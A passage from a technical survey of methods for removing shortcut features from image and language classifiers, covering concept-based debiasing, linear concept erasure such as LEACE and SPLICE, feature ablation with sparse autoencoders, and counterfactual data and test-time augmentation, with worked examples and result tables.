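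Bahadori and Heckerman (2021), in *Debiasing concept-based explanations with causal analysis*, propose a correction for concept scores that pick up other information from the image. Suppose annotators tick "webbed feet" more readily in sharp photographs. Sharpness then affects both the image $x$ and the concept label $c$, so the concept network learns to respond to sharpness. Their correction borrows two-stage regression from the literature on instrumental variables and uses the class $y$ as the instrument, a variable related to the true concept but not to sharpness. The first stage predicts the concept label from the class, which averages out the effect of sharpness. The second trains the network to predict this average from the image. The ideal result is

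$$\sum_y \mathbb{E}[c\mid y]\,P(y\mid x).$$

The correction works only if the contaminating factor is independent of the class, but a shortcut is associated with the class in the training data. With two classes, the formula makes every corrected concept a linear function of $P(y\mid x)$, the probability that an ideal ERM classifier would give. On Waterbirds, that probability depends on the background, so every corrected concept would too. The method suits nuisances like sharpness, but it cannot remove a shortcut unless something else, such as reweighting with auxiliary labels, has already removed the association between the shortcut and the class.

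### Concepts that nobody names

The methods so far depend on a list of words, which may not include the shortcut. Other methods derive the concepts from the images.

*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoBalT, a method that first trains a network without any labels to divide each image into a few regions, such as a bird's body and the trees behind it. It then assigns each region to the nearest entry in a learned dictionary. Each entry serves as a concept, and the images that contain it form a cluster. On Waterbirds, one cluster contained pictures with trees or bamboo, and another contained pictures with water.

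A second network then learns the task from rebalanced batches. To draw an image, the method picks a cluster $c$ at random, then picks a class $y$ with probability proportional to $|T_{c,y}|^{-\lambda}$, where $T_{c,y}$ is the set of images of class $y$ in cluster $c$, and takes an image from that set. At $\lambda=1$, rarer classes in a cluster are drawn more often than common ones. For example, if a cluster held exactly the Waterbirds training images with water, its 184 landbirds would make up 85% of the draws from it. The effect on a whole batch is weaker, because images also belong to clusters for other regions, such as parts of the bird.

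The rows of the table differ in how Arefin and colleagues decided when to stop training. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Method and stopping rule | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| CoBalT, group labels on the validation set | 90.6% | 88.0% |
| CoBalT, groups inferred from the concepts | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| CoBalT, average validation accuracy | 90.6% | 81.1% |

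These results are close to Group DRO's, and the methods in the last two rows use no shortcut labels. On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, CoBalT reached 80.0% worst-group accuracy, about three points above the best earlier method in the comparison. CoBalT balances many concepts at once, so nobody has to know how many shortcuts there are.

CoBalT does not distinguish shortcuts from intended features, however, so it balances a cluster of gull wings in the same way as a cluster of lakes. This should do little harm if intended features rarely occur in more than one class, since a cluster with only one class has nothing to balance, but it could do more harm where classes share many parts. The method also needs concepts to occupy separate regions of the image. Arefin and colleagues suspect that this limits its benefit on CelebA and on coloured digits, where colour and shape are in the same place.

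Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for shortcuts in a trained network that they cannot retrain. They need class-labelled images, some of which the network misclassifies. For each class, they cut patches from the images that the network assigns to it and factorise the patches' representations into a few non-negative concept vectors. On Waterbirds, one vector typically represents sea and another represents parts of a bird.

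They then study the mistakes. For each misclassified image, they move its representation $a$ one step in the direction that reduces the loss $L$,

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L,$$

where $d$ is the step size, and check which concepts appear or disappear. The idea is that a waterbird misclassified as a landbird still has the features of a waterbird, so what it lacks is probably the usual background. If the network relies on water, the step should add the sea concept. For a landbird misclassified as a waterbird, the step should remove it. The bias score is the average of two numbers: the net share of missed waterbirds in which the concept appears, and the net share of landbirds wrongly called waterbirds in which it disappears. If these are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.7.

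Vitry and colleagues treat concepts with a score above 0.55 as shortcuts and subtract their contribution from the representation of each test image. The table compares this with removing the same number of concepts at random.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.9% ± 1.5 | 43.4% ± 2.5 |
| Random concepts removed | 43.7% ± 8.5 | 45.4% ± 17.9 |
| High-scoring concepts removed | 63.8% ± 4.0 | 53.8% ± 4.1 |

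The gains are 17.9 and 10.4 points. On Waterbirds, random removal gave no improvement, so the choice of concepts mattered. On CelebA, the evidence is weaker because random removal varied so much between runs. The corrected Waterbirds network is only about as good as the ERM networks in several other papers, so this method is mainly useful when retraining is impossible. Vitry and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.55 by comparing scores with the known shortcuts in Waterbirds and coloured digits, so it depends on prior knowledge. The method also relies on the network's mistakes, so it would have few examples to use if the network made few mistakes on the available images.

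A third approach turns discovered concepts into shortcut labels. In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues train an image generator to rebuild each image from a set of separate concept codes. They fit a simple classifier to these codes and select the images in each class that it classifies most confidently. They treat the codes that contribute most to its predictions on those images, in both classes, as the shortcut. They then use the values of these codes to give every training image a pseudo-label.

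The method, D2CP, then trains one branch of a network to predict the class and another to predict the pseudo-label. It removes from each branch the directions the other uses, and trains with Group DRO on the pseudo-labelled groups. The second branch is meant to protect class information that the pseudo-labels accidentally contain. Zhao and colleagues report that D2CP achieves the best worst-group accuracy among methods without group labels on four benchmarks, while adjusting at most 0.22% of the model's parameters.

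D2CP assumes that the strongest cue is the shortcut, as EIIL and *Just Train Twice* do in other ways. It would probably fail on Lin and colleagues' second digit dataset, where the model should keep the strongest cue. Cleaner concepts make it easier to see what the method has chosen, without ensuring that the choice is correct.

### What people still have to judge

With a concept list, a person makes one decision per concept instead of one per image. Kazmierczak and colleagues made 57 decisions to split the Waterbirds concepts, compared with 4,795 background labels, and a larger training set would not have required more decisions. These decisions are easy for birds and backgrounds but harder in medicine, where someone has to know whether a dark border on a skin photograph comes from the lesion or the camera.

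Automatic filters have not replaced this judgement. Kim and colleagues used LLaVA to describe the training images and discarded concepts that resembled any word strongly correlated with a class. On the can openers and letter openers, the filter flagged "can", "person" and "opener". "Can" is the known shortcut, but "opener" names the objects the classifier has to recognise. A filter based on correlation would also flag "webbed feet" if the descriptions mentioned them often enough.

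With discovered concepts, a person sees the concept first and then has to decide what it is. Vitry and colleagues show the image patches in which each concept is strongest, together with names suggested by another model. For landbirds, these names included "bamboo", which is easily recognised as background. For blond hair, the names were mostly variations on "hair", and the patches suggested that the concept was hair length or shape. None of the concepts they found on CelebA correlated strongly with the person's sex, the shortcut that the benchmark measures. Long hair isn't part of being blond, so a developer would probably want to remove that concept, but they couldn't have known this from the score alone.

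## Erasing a concept from a model's internal representation

A developer who can't retrain a network can try concept erasure, which means deleting the shortcut from the network's representation and keeping the rest. This requires shortcut labels only for the examples used to fit the edit. But the shortcut is usually correlated with the task label in those examples, and an edit fitted on correlated data removes part of the intended feature and leaves part of the shortcut.

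### Null-space projection and LEACE

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative null-space projection, which has three steps.

1. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the shortcut from the representation. Its weights form a vector $w$, scaled to length one.
2. Replace every representation $x$ with $x-(w^{\top}x)\,w$. This removes the component along $w$, so the probe now gives every example the same output.
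3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until no probe does better than chance.

One round of erasure is rarely enough, because several directions can carry information about the same concept. A water background might affect both a colour feature and a texture feature, and a second probe can detect the background from whichever feature the first round did not remove.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated probes with a single formula. They prove that three conditions on a representation are equivalent:

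- For any convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.
- The average representation is the same for every value of the concept.
- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the concept.

They call the first condition linear guardedness. It follows from the second because a linear predictor's average output over a set of images equals its output at their average representation. If images with water and images with land have the same average representation, the predictor's average output is the same for both. With a convex loss, replacing every prediction with that shared average cannot raise the expected loss, so a constant does at least as well.

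A linear edit therefore has to remove the direction $\Sigma_{xv}=\mathrm{Cov}(x,v)$, where $v$ is the concept. Many edits do this, and LEACE is the one that moves the representations least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[x]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $P$ projects onto the direction $W\Sigma_{xv}$, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, LEACE removes at most one dimension, while null-space projection removes one per round.

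The guarantee holds on the data used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe fitted and tested on those same data will perform at chance by construction, so this common check provides no evidence about new data. On new data, the squared difference remaining between the two averages is roughly proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of labelled examples. A ResNet-50's last representation has 2,048 dimensions, so a few hundred shortcut labels would leave a large error unless the developer first reduced the number of dimensions.

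### The failure worked by hand

Suppose a representation has just two features. The bird feature $y$ is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the background feature $v$ is 1 for water and −1 for land. As in the reweighting example, each feature takes its two values equally often, and the two features agree in 90% of the training data. The average of $yv$ is then $0.9-0.1=0.8$, so the covariance of $(y,v)$ with $v$ is $(0.8,\,1)$.

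LEACE subtracts from each feature the part that $v$ predicts linearly. The second feature disappears, and the first becomes $y-0.8v$.

| Group | Share of training data | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Landbird on water | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| Landbird on land | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

In the training data, the remaining feature $y-0.8v$ has covariance $0.8-0.8=0$ with $v$. If bird and background become independent at test time, the covariance is −0.8, and if they agree only 10% of the time, it is −1.6. In both cases the feature depends on the background, in the direction opposite to the original dependence.

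A threshold at zero still separates the birds in the table, but it would not if the features were noisy. Suppose the bird feature contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Before erasure, this feature alone classifies 97.7% of every group correctly. After erasure, its accuracy falls to 65.5% on the common groups, where birds match their background, and rises to over 99.9% on the rare groups, where they don't.

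A linear rule can also still predict the concept from a linearly guarded representation. In the noiseless example, $y-0.8v$ is positive for every waterbird, so guessing "water" whenever it is positive gives the right background 90% of the time. Training with a convex loss does not find this rule, because the examples it gets wrong are a ninth as common as those it gets right but lie nine times as far from zero.

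Null-space projection fails differently on the same data. A least-squares probe for the background puts all its weight on $v$, so the first round removes $v$ and leaves $y$, as desired. But $y$ predicts the background 90% of the time, so the second round removes $y$ too, leaving nothing. Reducing the probe to chance accuracy is therefore the wrong goal on correlated data.

LEACE and null-space projection both work once the data are reweighted to imitate the unconfounded distribution. The weighted average of $yv$ is zero, so the covariance with $v$ becomes $(0,1)$ and LEACE leaves $y$ intact. Null-space projection stops after one round because $y$ no longer predicts $v$ in the weighted data.

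### Why stronger erasure does not help

The hand calculation requires marginal independence on raw data, a mistake also found in the causal analysis. He et al. prove the general result for a binary label and a binary concept. If the two are associated and the representation is linearly guarded, then any linear score whose average differs between the classes must also differ on average between the concept's values within at least one class. A useful linear classifier on such a representation must therefore depend on the shortcut.

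They also derive how much this costs. Let $\beta$ be the difference between the share of waterbirds among photographs with water and the share among photographs with land, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. Under normal noise and equal separation on both backgrounds, the probability of ranking a waterbird on water above a landbird on land falls from $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt2)$ to

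$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. In the noisy example, $\beta=0.8$ and $\Delta=4$, so the probability falls from 99.8% to 71%. He and colleagues report that losses predicted in this way tracked the measured ones across 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA.

The conflict remains even when erasure protects against non-linear classifiers, because it also arises when the representation must be fully independent of the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the same limit without a task label. When the information worth keeping is entangled with the concept, no edit can perfectly erase the concept and perfectly preserve the rest.

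Recent non-linear methods are designed to achieve a better compromise. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) changes the representation gradually and finds that erasure does less damage in more capable models, whose representations separate concepts better. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) restricts each edit to the region where natural representations lie, to spare correlated concepts. These methods could limit collateral damage, but they still require choosing the data used to define the concept.

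### Kumar and colleagues on probes

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) had already shown in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that erasing a concept with probes can fail even under conditions chosen to favour it. They assume that the representation divides into separate task features and concept features, and that a linear rule can classify the concept perfectly from the concept features alone. A probe therefore gains no accuracy from the task features.

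A probe trained to predict a concept may use task features even when the concept features are sufficient. The theory covers max-margin probes, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. A clean probe uses only the concept features. If the task features also separate the concept labels on the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary, the max-margin probe will give the task features some weight, because this moves those examples further from the boundary.

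For example, let the bird feature $y$ again be 1 or −1. Let the background feature $b$ be 1 or −1 when bird and background match, and 2 or −2 when they don't. A probe that uses only the background is always right, and the matched examples are the nearest to its boundary, at distance 1. Giving the bird half as much weight as the background puts every example at distance 1.34, so the max-margin probe uses these weights. Projecting out this probe's direction turns the bird feature into $0.8y-0.4b$. A classifier that had used only the bird feature now depends on the background too.

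The theorem about null-space projection generalises this example. If the probe uses both concept and task features, the first projection mixes them in the representation, and later projections cannot undo the mixing. If the probe uses only task features, the first projection damages those and leaves the concept untouched. Each further projection along a new direction shrinks the representation, so enough rounds can reduce it to zero.

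Kumar and colleagues tested this without the simplifying assumptions. They trained text classifiers on examples that all had the same concept value, so that the classifiers did not use the concept. Correct erasure should leave such a classifier's predictions unchanged. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the concept, null-space projection reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On two collections of tweets, with the author's gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60%.

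Stopping erasure early, the usual remedy, can leave a worse classifier than the original. On a synthetic dataset with 80% agreement, Kumar and colleagues measured how much the predicted probability changed when they added the concept to the text or removed it. By the time erasure had begun to reduce accuracy, the change was about 25 percentage points, larger than before erasure.

Adversarial removal trains the representation and the probe together. The probe is trained to predict the concept, while the representation is trained to raise the probe's error and lower the error on the main task. Kumar and colleagues prove that some representations that keep the concept features have a larger margin on the main task than a clean representation, without making the probe any more accurate. Under further conditions, they also score better on the combined objective.

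They measure the result with a spuriousness score, $\lvert 1-A/A^{*}\rvert$, where $A$ is the classifier's accuracy on the minority groups and $A^{*}$ is that of a clean classifier. If these are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.25. On MultiNLI, adversarial removal scored lower than ERM but still well above zero. It did not significantly reduce the score on the other three datasets, and on the synthetic one it raised the score above ERM's, which was zero.

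The theorems assume a fixed representation in which the features are already separate, which real networks rarely have. In their main null-space experiments, Kumar and colleagues also kept the task classifier fixed after erasure, whereas a developer removing a shortcut would normally refit it. But refitting cannot restore features that the projection has deleted, and erasure failed in a similar way on Waterbirds even with a refitted last layer.

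### Finding the task features at the same time

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, address the mixing by fitting two logistic regressions at once, one for the bird label and one for the background label, and forcing their weight vectors to be perpendicular. Their method projects out the bird direction and refits both regressions, repeating this until it finds no more bird directions. The background direction found at the end should contain little information about the bird. The method removes that direction and repeats the search for the next background direction.

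A direction counts as background if it passes two tests. It must predict the background better than always guessing the more common value would, and better than it predicts the bird. Earlier methods used only the first test, which a bird direction passes easily when bird and background are correlated in the data.

The table shows accuracy on Waterbirds when bird and background matched in 90% of training images and were independent in test images. The middle columns average the two groups of each kind.

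| Method | Bird matches background | Bird does not match | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.2% | 75.2% | 72.4% |
| Adversarial removal | 95.5% | 73.8% | 70.2% |
| Null-space projection | 75.7% | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| LEACE | 69.8% | 93.3% | 61.1% |
| Joint subspace estimation | 90.3% | 89.6% | 87.8% |

LEACE did worse than no erasure, and its errors were in the common groups, as in the hand calculation. Null-space projection showed the same reversal. Joint estimation removed nearly all of the gap, and its worst-group accuracy was as high as when bird and background were independent in the training data.

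This success depends on the assumption that the two sets of directions are perpendicular. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.9% to 74.4% as the agreement in training rose from 50% to 90%. On MultiNLI, with exclamation marks as the shortcut, the method did no better than LEACE, and Holstege and colleagues suspect that BERT's representation mixes the two concepts. The method also needs both labels on every example used for fitting, which amounts to full group labels. The researchers found it competitive with Group DRO and other reweighting methods, so one would choose it to avoid retraining the network or to see which directions it uses.

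### Preserving the covariance with the label

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep LEACE's guarantee and add a constraint. Their method, SPLICE, looks for the smallest linear edit $P$ that satisfies

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,v)=0,\qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)=\mathrm{Cov}(x,y).$$

The edit removes the covariance with the concept and leaves the covariance with the task label unchanged. This is possible unless the two covariances point in the same direction.

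The constraint matters because LEACE can remove most of the linear signal for the task. In a collection of online biographies, the researchers made the labels "professor" and "male" agree in 90% of cases. LEACE then preserved 7% of the squared length of the representation's covariance with the profession. The hand example, with the same agreement, gives 8%.

However, SPLICE does not recover the lost feature. In the hand example it leaves $(y-0.8v)/0.36$, which is the same mixture on a larger scale. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two edits remove the same directions, refitting the last layer without regularisation gives identical predictions. The larger scale helps only when the last layer stays fixed, or when a penalty on large weights would suppress a weak feature. With such a penalty, SPLICE had higher worst-group accuracy than LEACE on the biographies as the correlation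 grew. On the full biography dataset, with 28 professions, both methods had 81.6% accuracy after refitting.

Erasure is a more natural fit for language models, since refitting their last layer is often impractical. The researchers gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured how the odds of continuing with "he" instead of "she" depended on two scores for the profession. The stereotype score is high for "plumber", while the factual gender score is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The figures give the factor by which the odds change when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no dependence.

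| Model | Erasure | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.2 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLICE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly removed the dependence on stereotype, and SPLICE kept more of the dependence on fact. On the two Llama 2 models, SPLICE raised the dependence on fact well above its original level, which is consistent with the rescaling in the hand example. The stereotype factors below 1 also look like the small reversal that erasure on correlated data produces. Performance on a second task fell when the researchers applied SPLICE to more layers, and they have no theory of when preserving the covariance is the best choice.

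*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves a limit on any linear edit of this kind. If two directions of length one have a dot product of $\rho$, a linear map that deletes one and preserves the other must stretch some representations by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^{2}}$. That factor is 1.7 at $\rho=0.8$ and 7.1 at $\rho=0.99$, so the edit would considerably amplify noise when the two concepts are nearly parallel.

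### Fitting the concept on uncorrelated data

The hand example suggests a simpler solution, which is to keep the erasure method and change the data used to fit it. The developer can weight the examples, draw equal numbers from each group, or use a concept set of water scenes without birds. Labelling the background only among waterbirds would also work in principle, because the type of bird is then constant and a probe cannot use it.

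The existing experiments only partly support this. When bird and background were independent in the Waterbirds training data, worst-group accuracy was 87.3% for ERM, 87.4% with null-space projection and 87.6% with LEACE. Null-space projection fitted on uncorrelated data also did not ruin Kumar and colleagues' MultiNLI classifier. Erasure fitted on uncorrelated data therefore seems to do little harm. But neither experiment tests whether it can correct a network that has learned a shortcut, because the Waterbirds networks were also trained on uncorrelated data and the MultiNLI classifier did not rely on the shortcut to begin with.

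He and colleagues modify LEACE to make the comparison within each class. Their version, TC-LEACE, computes the representation's covariance with the concept in each class and removes those directions, at most two of them. In the hand example, the covariance of $(y,v)$ with $v$ among waterbirds is $(0,\,0.36)$, so the method removes only the dependence on $v$ and leaves $y$. TC-LEACE needs no weights, and it enforces a linear form of the conditional independence that the causal model requires. Fitting it requires both class and concept labels, but the fitted edit can be applied to new images without either.

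They tested TC-LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which 1,423 of the scans show. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the scans with a tube and 11% of those without. TC-LEACE recovered most of the task performance that linear classifiers lost under LEACE. Within each diagnosis, classifiers could detect the tube about as well after TC-LEACE as after LEACE. They wanted to share representations without revealing a patient's treatment, so they did not test what happens when the association between tube and diagnosis changes.

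### Penalising sensitivity to the concept direction

Erasure changes the representation and hopes that the classifier built on it will behave. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, leave the representation in place and train the later layers not to respond to the concept. If $a(x)$ is the representation of image $x$, $f$ the output computed from it and $h$ a concept activation vector, they add the penalty

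$$\lambda\,\big(h^{\top}\nabla_{a}f(a(x))\big)^{2}.$$

The term in brackets is how fast the output changes as the representation moves along the concept direction. The penalty needs no shortcut labels beyond those used to fit $h$. It was applied to several image networks and to data that included skin lesions and hand X-rays.

The penalty protects against the shortcut only if $h$ points in the right direction. Take the linear classifier $w_y y+w_v v$ from the hand example. If $h=(0,1)$, the penalty is $\lambda w_v^{2}$, which pushes the weight on the background towards zero. If $h$ is the covariance direction from the correlated data, $(0.8,1)$, the penalty is $\lambda(0.8w_y+w_v)^{2}$. This is zero when $w_v=-0.8w_y$, which gives $y-0.8v$ again. Dreyer and colleagues stress that directions taken from a probe's weights, such as those of a support vector machine, can diverge from the concept,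 and recommend more robust estimates. In the hand example, the estimate also needs data in which $y$ and $v$ are uncorrelated.

### When label and shortcut always coincide

All these methods need some training examples in which the class and the concept disagree. If bird and background agreed in every training image, LEACE would remove both features, while TC-LEACE would remove neither because the background would not vary within a class.

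In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use human judgment to get around the lack of overlap. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using a language model's representation of their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps.

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained on general text, rewrites the language model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as female pronouns or medical work.
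2. An attribution method finds the features that most affect the classifier's output.
3. A person looks at the texts in which each feature is active and decides whether it is relevant to profession.
4. The method sets the irrelevant features to zero. It can also refit the classifier on the same biographies with those features missing.

On test data with men and women in both professions, accuracy rose from about 62% to about 88%, then to 93% after refitting. A classifier trained on balanced biographies also reached about 93%. The person judged only several dozen features and did not label any biographies by gender.

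Two kinds of outside information replaced the missing examples. First, the autoencoder learned from text in which gender and profession vary separately, so it could represent them as different features even though they could not be distinguished using the biographies alone. Second, the person knew that pronouns do not determine whether someone is a nurse. By Lin and colleagues' theorem, this knowledge cannot come from inputs and labels alone. If the person misread a feature, the training data could not reveal the mistake.

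Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of judgement while fine-tuning a language model. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, they identify directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts and project them out at every training step. The model cannot lower its training loss by using those directions, so it has to fit the data in some other way. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the projection.

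The main example is a model that gives harmful answers to general questions after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Removing the chosen directions during fine-tuning reduced such answers about tenfold, without changing the training data or reducing performance on the narrow task. The method depends on finding a direction for the unwanted concept before the harm appears in use. If the interpretability tools do not isolate that concept, or if its direction also carries something the task needs, the person choosing directions has no good option.

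## Changing the shortcut in the input

A developer can also change the shortcut in the input instead of modifying the network. For example, a language model can rewrite a biography of a woman as a biography of a man while keeping the career it describes. The developer must know what the shortcut is and what values it can take, and needs an editor that can change one value into another. The developer can then add the edited inputs to the training data, or run a trained model on them and average its predictions.

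### Adding edited copies to the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training examples in which the shortcut has changed and the label has not. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, apply it to hospital notes. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers, so a classifier that diagnoses patients from their notes can use a caregiver's writing style as a shortcut. Feder and colleagues therefore estimate the note that each caregiver would have written about each patient. With $N$ patients and $K$ caregivers, the classifier $h$ minimises

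$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell\big(h(\hat x_i(c)),y_i\big),$$

where $\hat x_i(c)$ is the estimated note by caregiver $c$ about patient $i$.

If the edits were exact, every caregiver would appear equally often with every condition, and the expected loss would equal the risk under an unconfounded distribution. Reweighting targets the same risk but relies heavily on a few rare examples, whereas with exact edits every example would count equally. Feder and colleagues' error bound for augmentation therefore lacks the factor that makes reweighting worse as the association between caregiver and condition grows. However, the bound includes the distance between the edited notes and the notes the caregivers would really have written, which more data does not reduce.

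The editor can easily mistake facts about a caregiver's patients for the caregiver's style. For example, if one caregiver mostly sees people with high blood pressure and always records it, a language model imitating this caregiver might add a false blood pressure reading to another patient's note. To prevent this, Feder and colleagues match patients on recorded data such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs. They assume that, among patients with the same recorded data, which caregiver a patient sees is independent of what each caregiver would have written.

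They produce the edits in two ways. The first is to ask a language model to rewrite a note in the style of the target caregiver's notes about matched patients. The second applies difference-in-differences estimation, a method from economics, to the notes' representations. It finds a matched patient whose discharge summary the target caregiver wrote, and computes the change in representation from that patient's progress note to the summary. It then adds this change to the representation of a progress note written earlier in the original patient's stay. If the matched patient's representation changed from $(1,0)$ to $(3,1)$, the method adds $(2,1)$. The result is a vector, so a doctor cannot read it to check for mistakes.

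Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on notes from one hospital and tested them on notes from others. For finding medical conditions, the difference-in-differences version raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8. It did better than reweighting, Group DRO and a maximum mean discrepancy penalty. The gain was smaller for finding demographic details, where the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.9 with augmentation, 70.0 with reweighting and 66.9 with ordinary training.

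They tested the rewriting version on restaurant reviews, using GPT-4 to write the edits. The classifier had to predict whether the overall rating was at least three out of five, and the shortcut was whether the review mentioned food.

| Method | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, shortcut added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 84% | 68% |
| Rewrites in the style of a random review | 80% | 62% |
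| Rewrites in the style of a review with matching ratings | 84% | 70% |
| Rewrites that also change whether the review mentions food | 84% | 75% |

Careless rewriting did worse than no rewriting. The last method also had more edited reviews to learn from (2,537, compared with 1,000 and 926 for the other two), so part of its lead may come from the extra data.

Like reweighting, this form of augmentation needs the caregiver's identity for every training note. It also needs the data used for matching, but it may let the model learn more from each labelled example.

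### Averaging over edits of a single input

Editing the inputs of a trained model requires no training data. In *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, Cotta and Maddison (2024) have a language model rewrite an input to hide the shortcut, rewrite it again to include a randomly chosen shortcut value, and then make a prediction. They repeat this several times and take the majority prediction. In their experiments, this reduced bias more consistently than instructing the model to be fair.

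In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues ask which average of the predictions is best. Let $\tau(x,s)$ be the input $x$ edited to have shortcut value $s$, and let $M$ be the model's predicted probability that the label is 1. Counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA) predicts

$$f_w(x)=\sum_s w_s(x)\,M(\tau(x,s)),$$

where the weights $w_s(x)$ sum to one. Every input is edited to every value, so the value it arrived with no longer matters, as long as it does not affect the weights.

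The analysis uses the anti-causal graph from earlier, in which the intended feature $X^{*}$ and the shortcut $S$ are independent within each class. It also assumes that the editor changes only the shortcut and that the model outputs the exact training probabilities. For an input whose intended feature is $x^{*}$, the prediction on an edit is then $P(Y=1\mid x^{*},s)$. By Bayes' theorem, its odds are

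$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x^{*},s)}{P(Y=0\mid x^{*},s)}=\frac{P(Y=1)\,P(x^{*}\mid Y=1)\,P(s\mid Y=1)}{P(Y=0)\,P(x^{*}\mid Y=0)\,P(s\mid Y=0)}.$$

The factors that do not involve $s$ combine into the odds given $x^{*}$ alone, which are the odds that the optimal risk-invariant predictor $f^{*}$ gives. Taking logarithms,

$$\operatorname{logit} M(\tau(x,s))=\operatorname{logit} f^{*}(x)+\lambda(s),\qquad \lambda(s)=\log\frac{P(s\mid Y=1)}{P(s\mid Y=0)},$$

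where $\operatorname{logit} p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds. An edit to value $s$ therefore shifts the optimal log-odds by the same amount for every input.

Suppose the classifier must distinguish paralegals (label 1) from attorneys (label 0), and 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. Then $\lambda(\text{woman})=\log(0.95/0.05)\approx2.94$ and $\lambda(\text{man})\approx-2.94$. Editing a biography to describe a woman multiplies the odds of "paralegal" by 19, and editing it to describe a man divides them by 19.

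| Probability of "paralegal" from career details alone | Edited to a man | Edited to a woman | Equal-weight average | Optimal weight on "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% | 82.6% | 42% | 23% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 95.0% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 17.4% | 98.7% | 58% | 77% |
| 95% | 50.0% | 99.7% | 75% | 90.5% |

The equal-weight average puts the biographies in the right order, and so does either edit on its own. This holds for any fixed weights, because the prediction on every edit rises with $f^{*}(x)$, and so does their weighted average. AUROC depends only on the order, so under these assumptions fixed weights reach the same AUROC as the optimal predictor. But the probabilities are wrong, and the equal-weight average gives only 58% to a biography whose career details make "paralegal" 80% likely.

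### Weights from the model's own likelihoods

Averaging the predictions for the edited inputs recovers the correct probability if each prediction is weighted by $P(s\mid x^{*})$, the share of training examples with the same intended feature that have shortcut value $s$. Among biographies whose career details make "paralegal" 80% likely, $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.05=77\%$ describe women. The weighted average is therefore $0.77\times98.7\%+0.23\times17.4\%=80\%$.

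These shares depend on the training data, which the user of a finished model doesn't have. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. The model should assign a higher probability to a biography full of paralegal work when it describes a woman, because that combination appeared more often in training. Each edited text's weight is its probability divided by the sum of the probabilities of all the edited texts.

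This recovers the optimal weights under two further assumptions. The model's text probabilities must match the training distribution, and the edits must be equally natural apart from the shortcut. A text's likelihood is a product over all its words, so a small difference in phrasing can change it greatly. If the edit to "man" includes an awkward phrase that makes the text a hundred times less likely, weights of 50% each become 1% and 99%.

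Matton and colleagues use three tests on a batch of unlabelled inputs to decide whether to trust the likelihood weights. If any test fails, they use equal weights.

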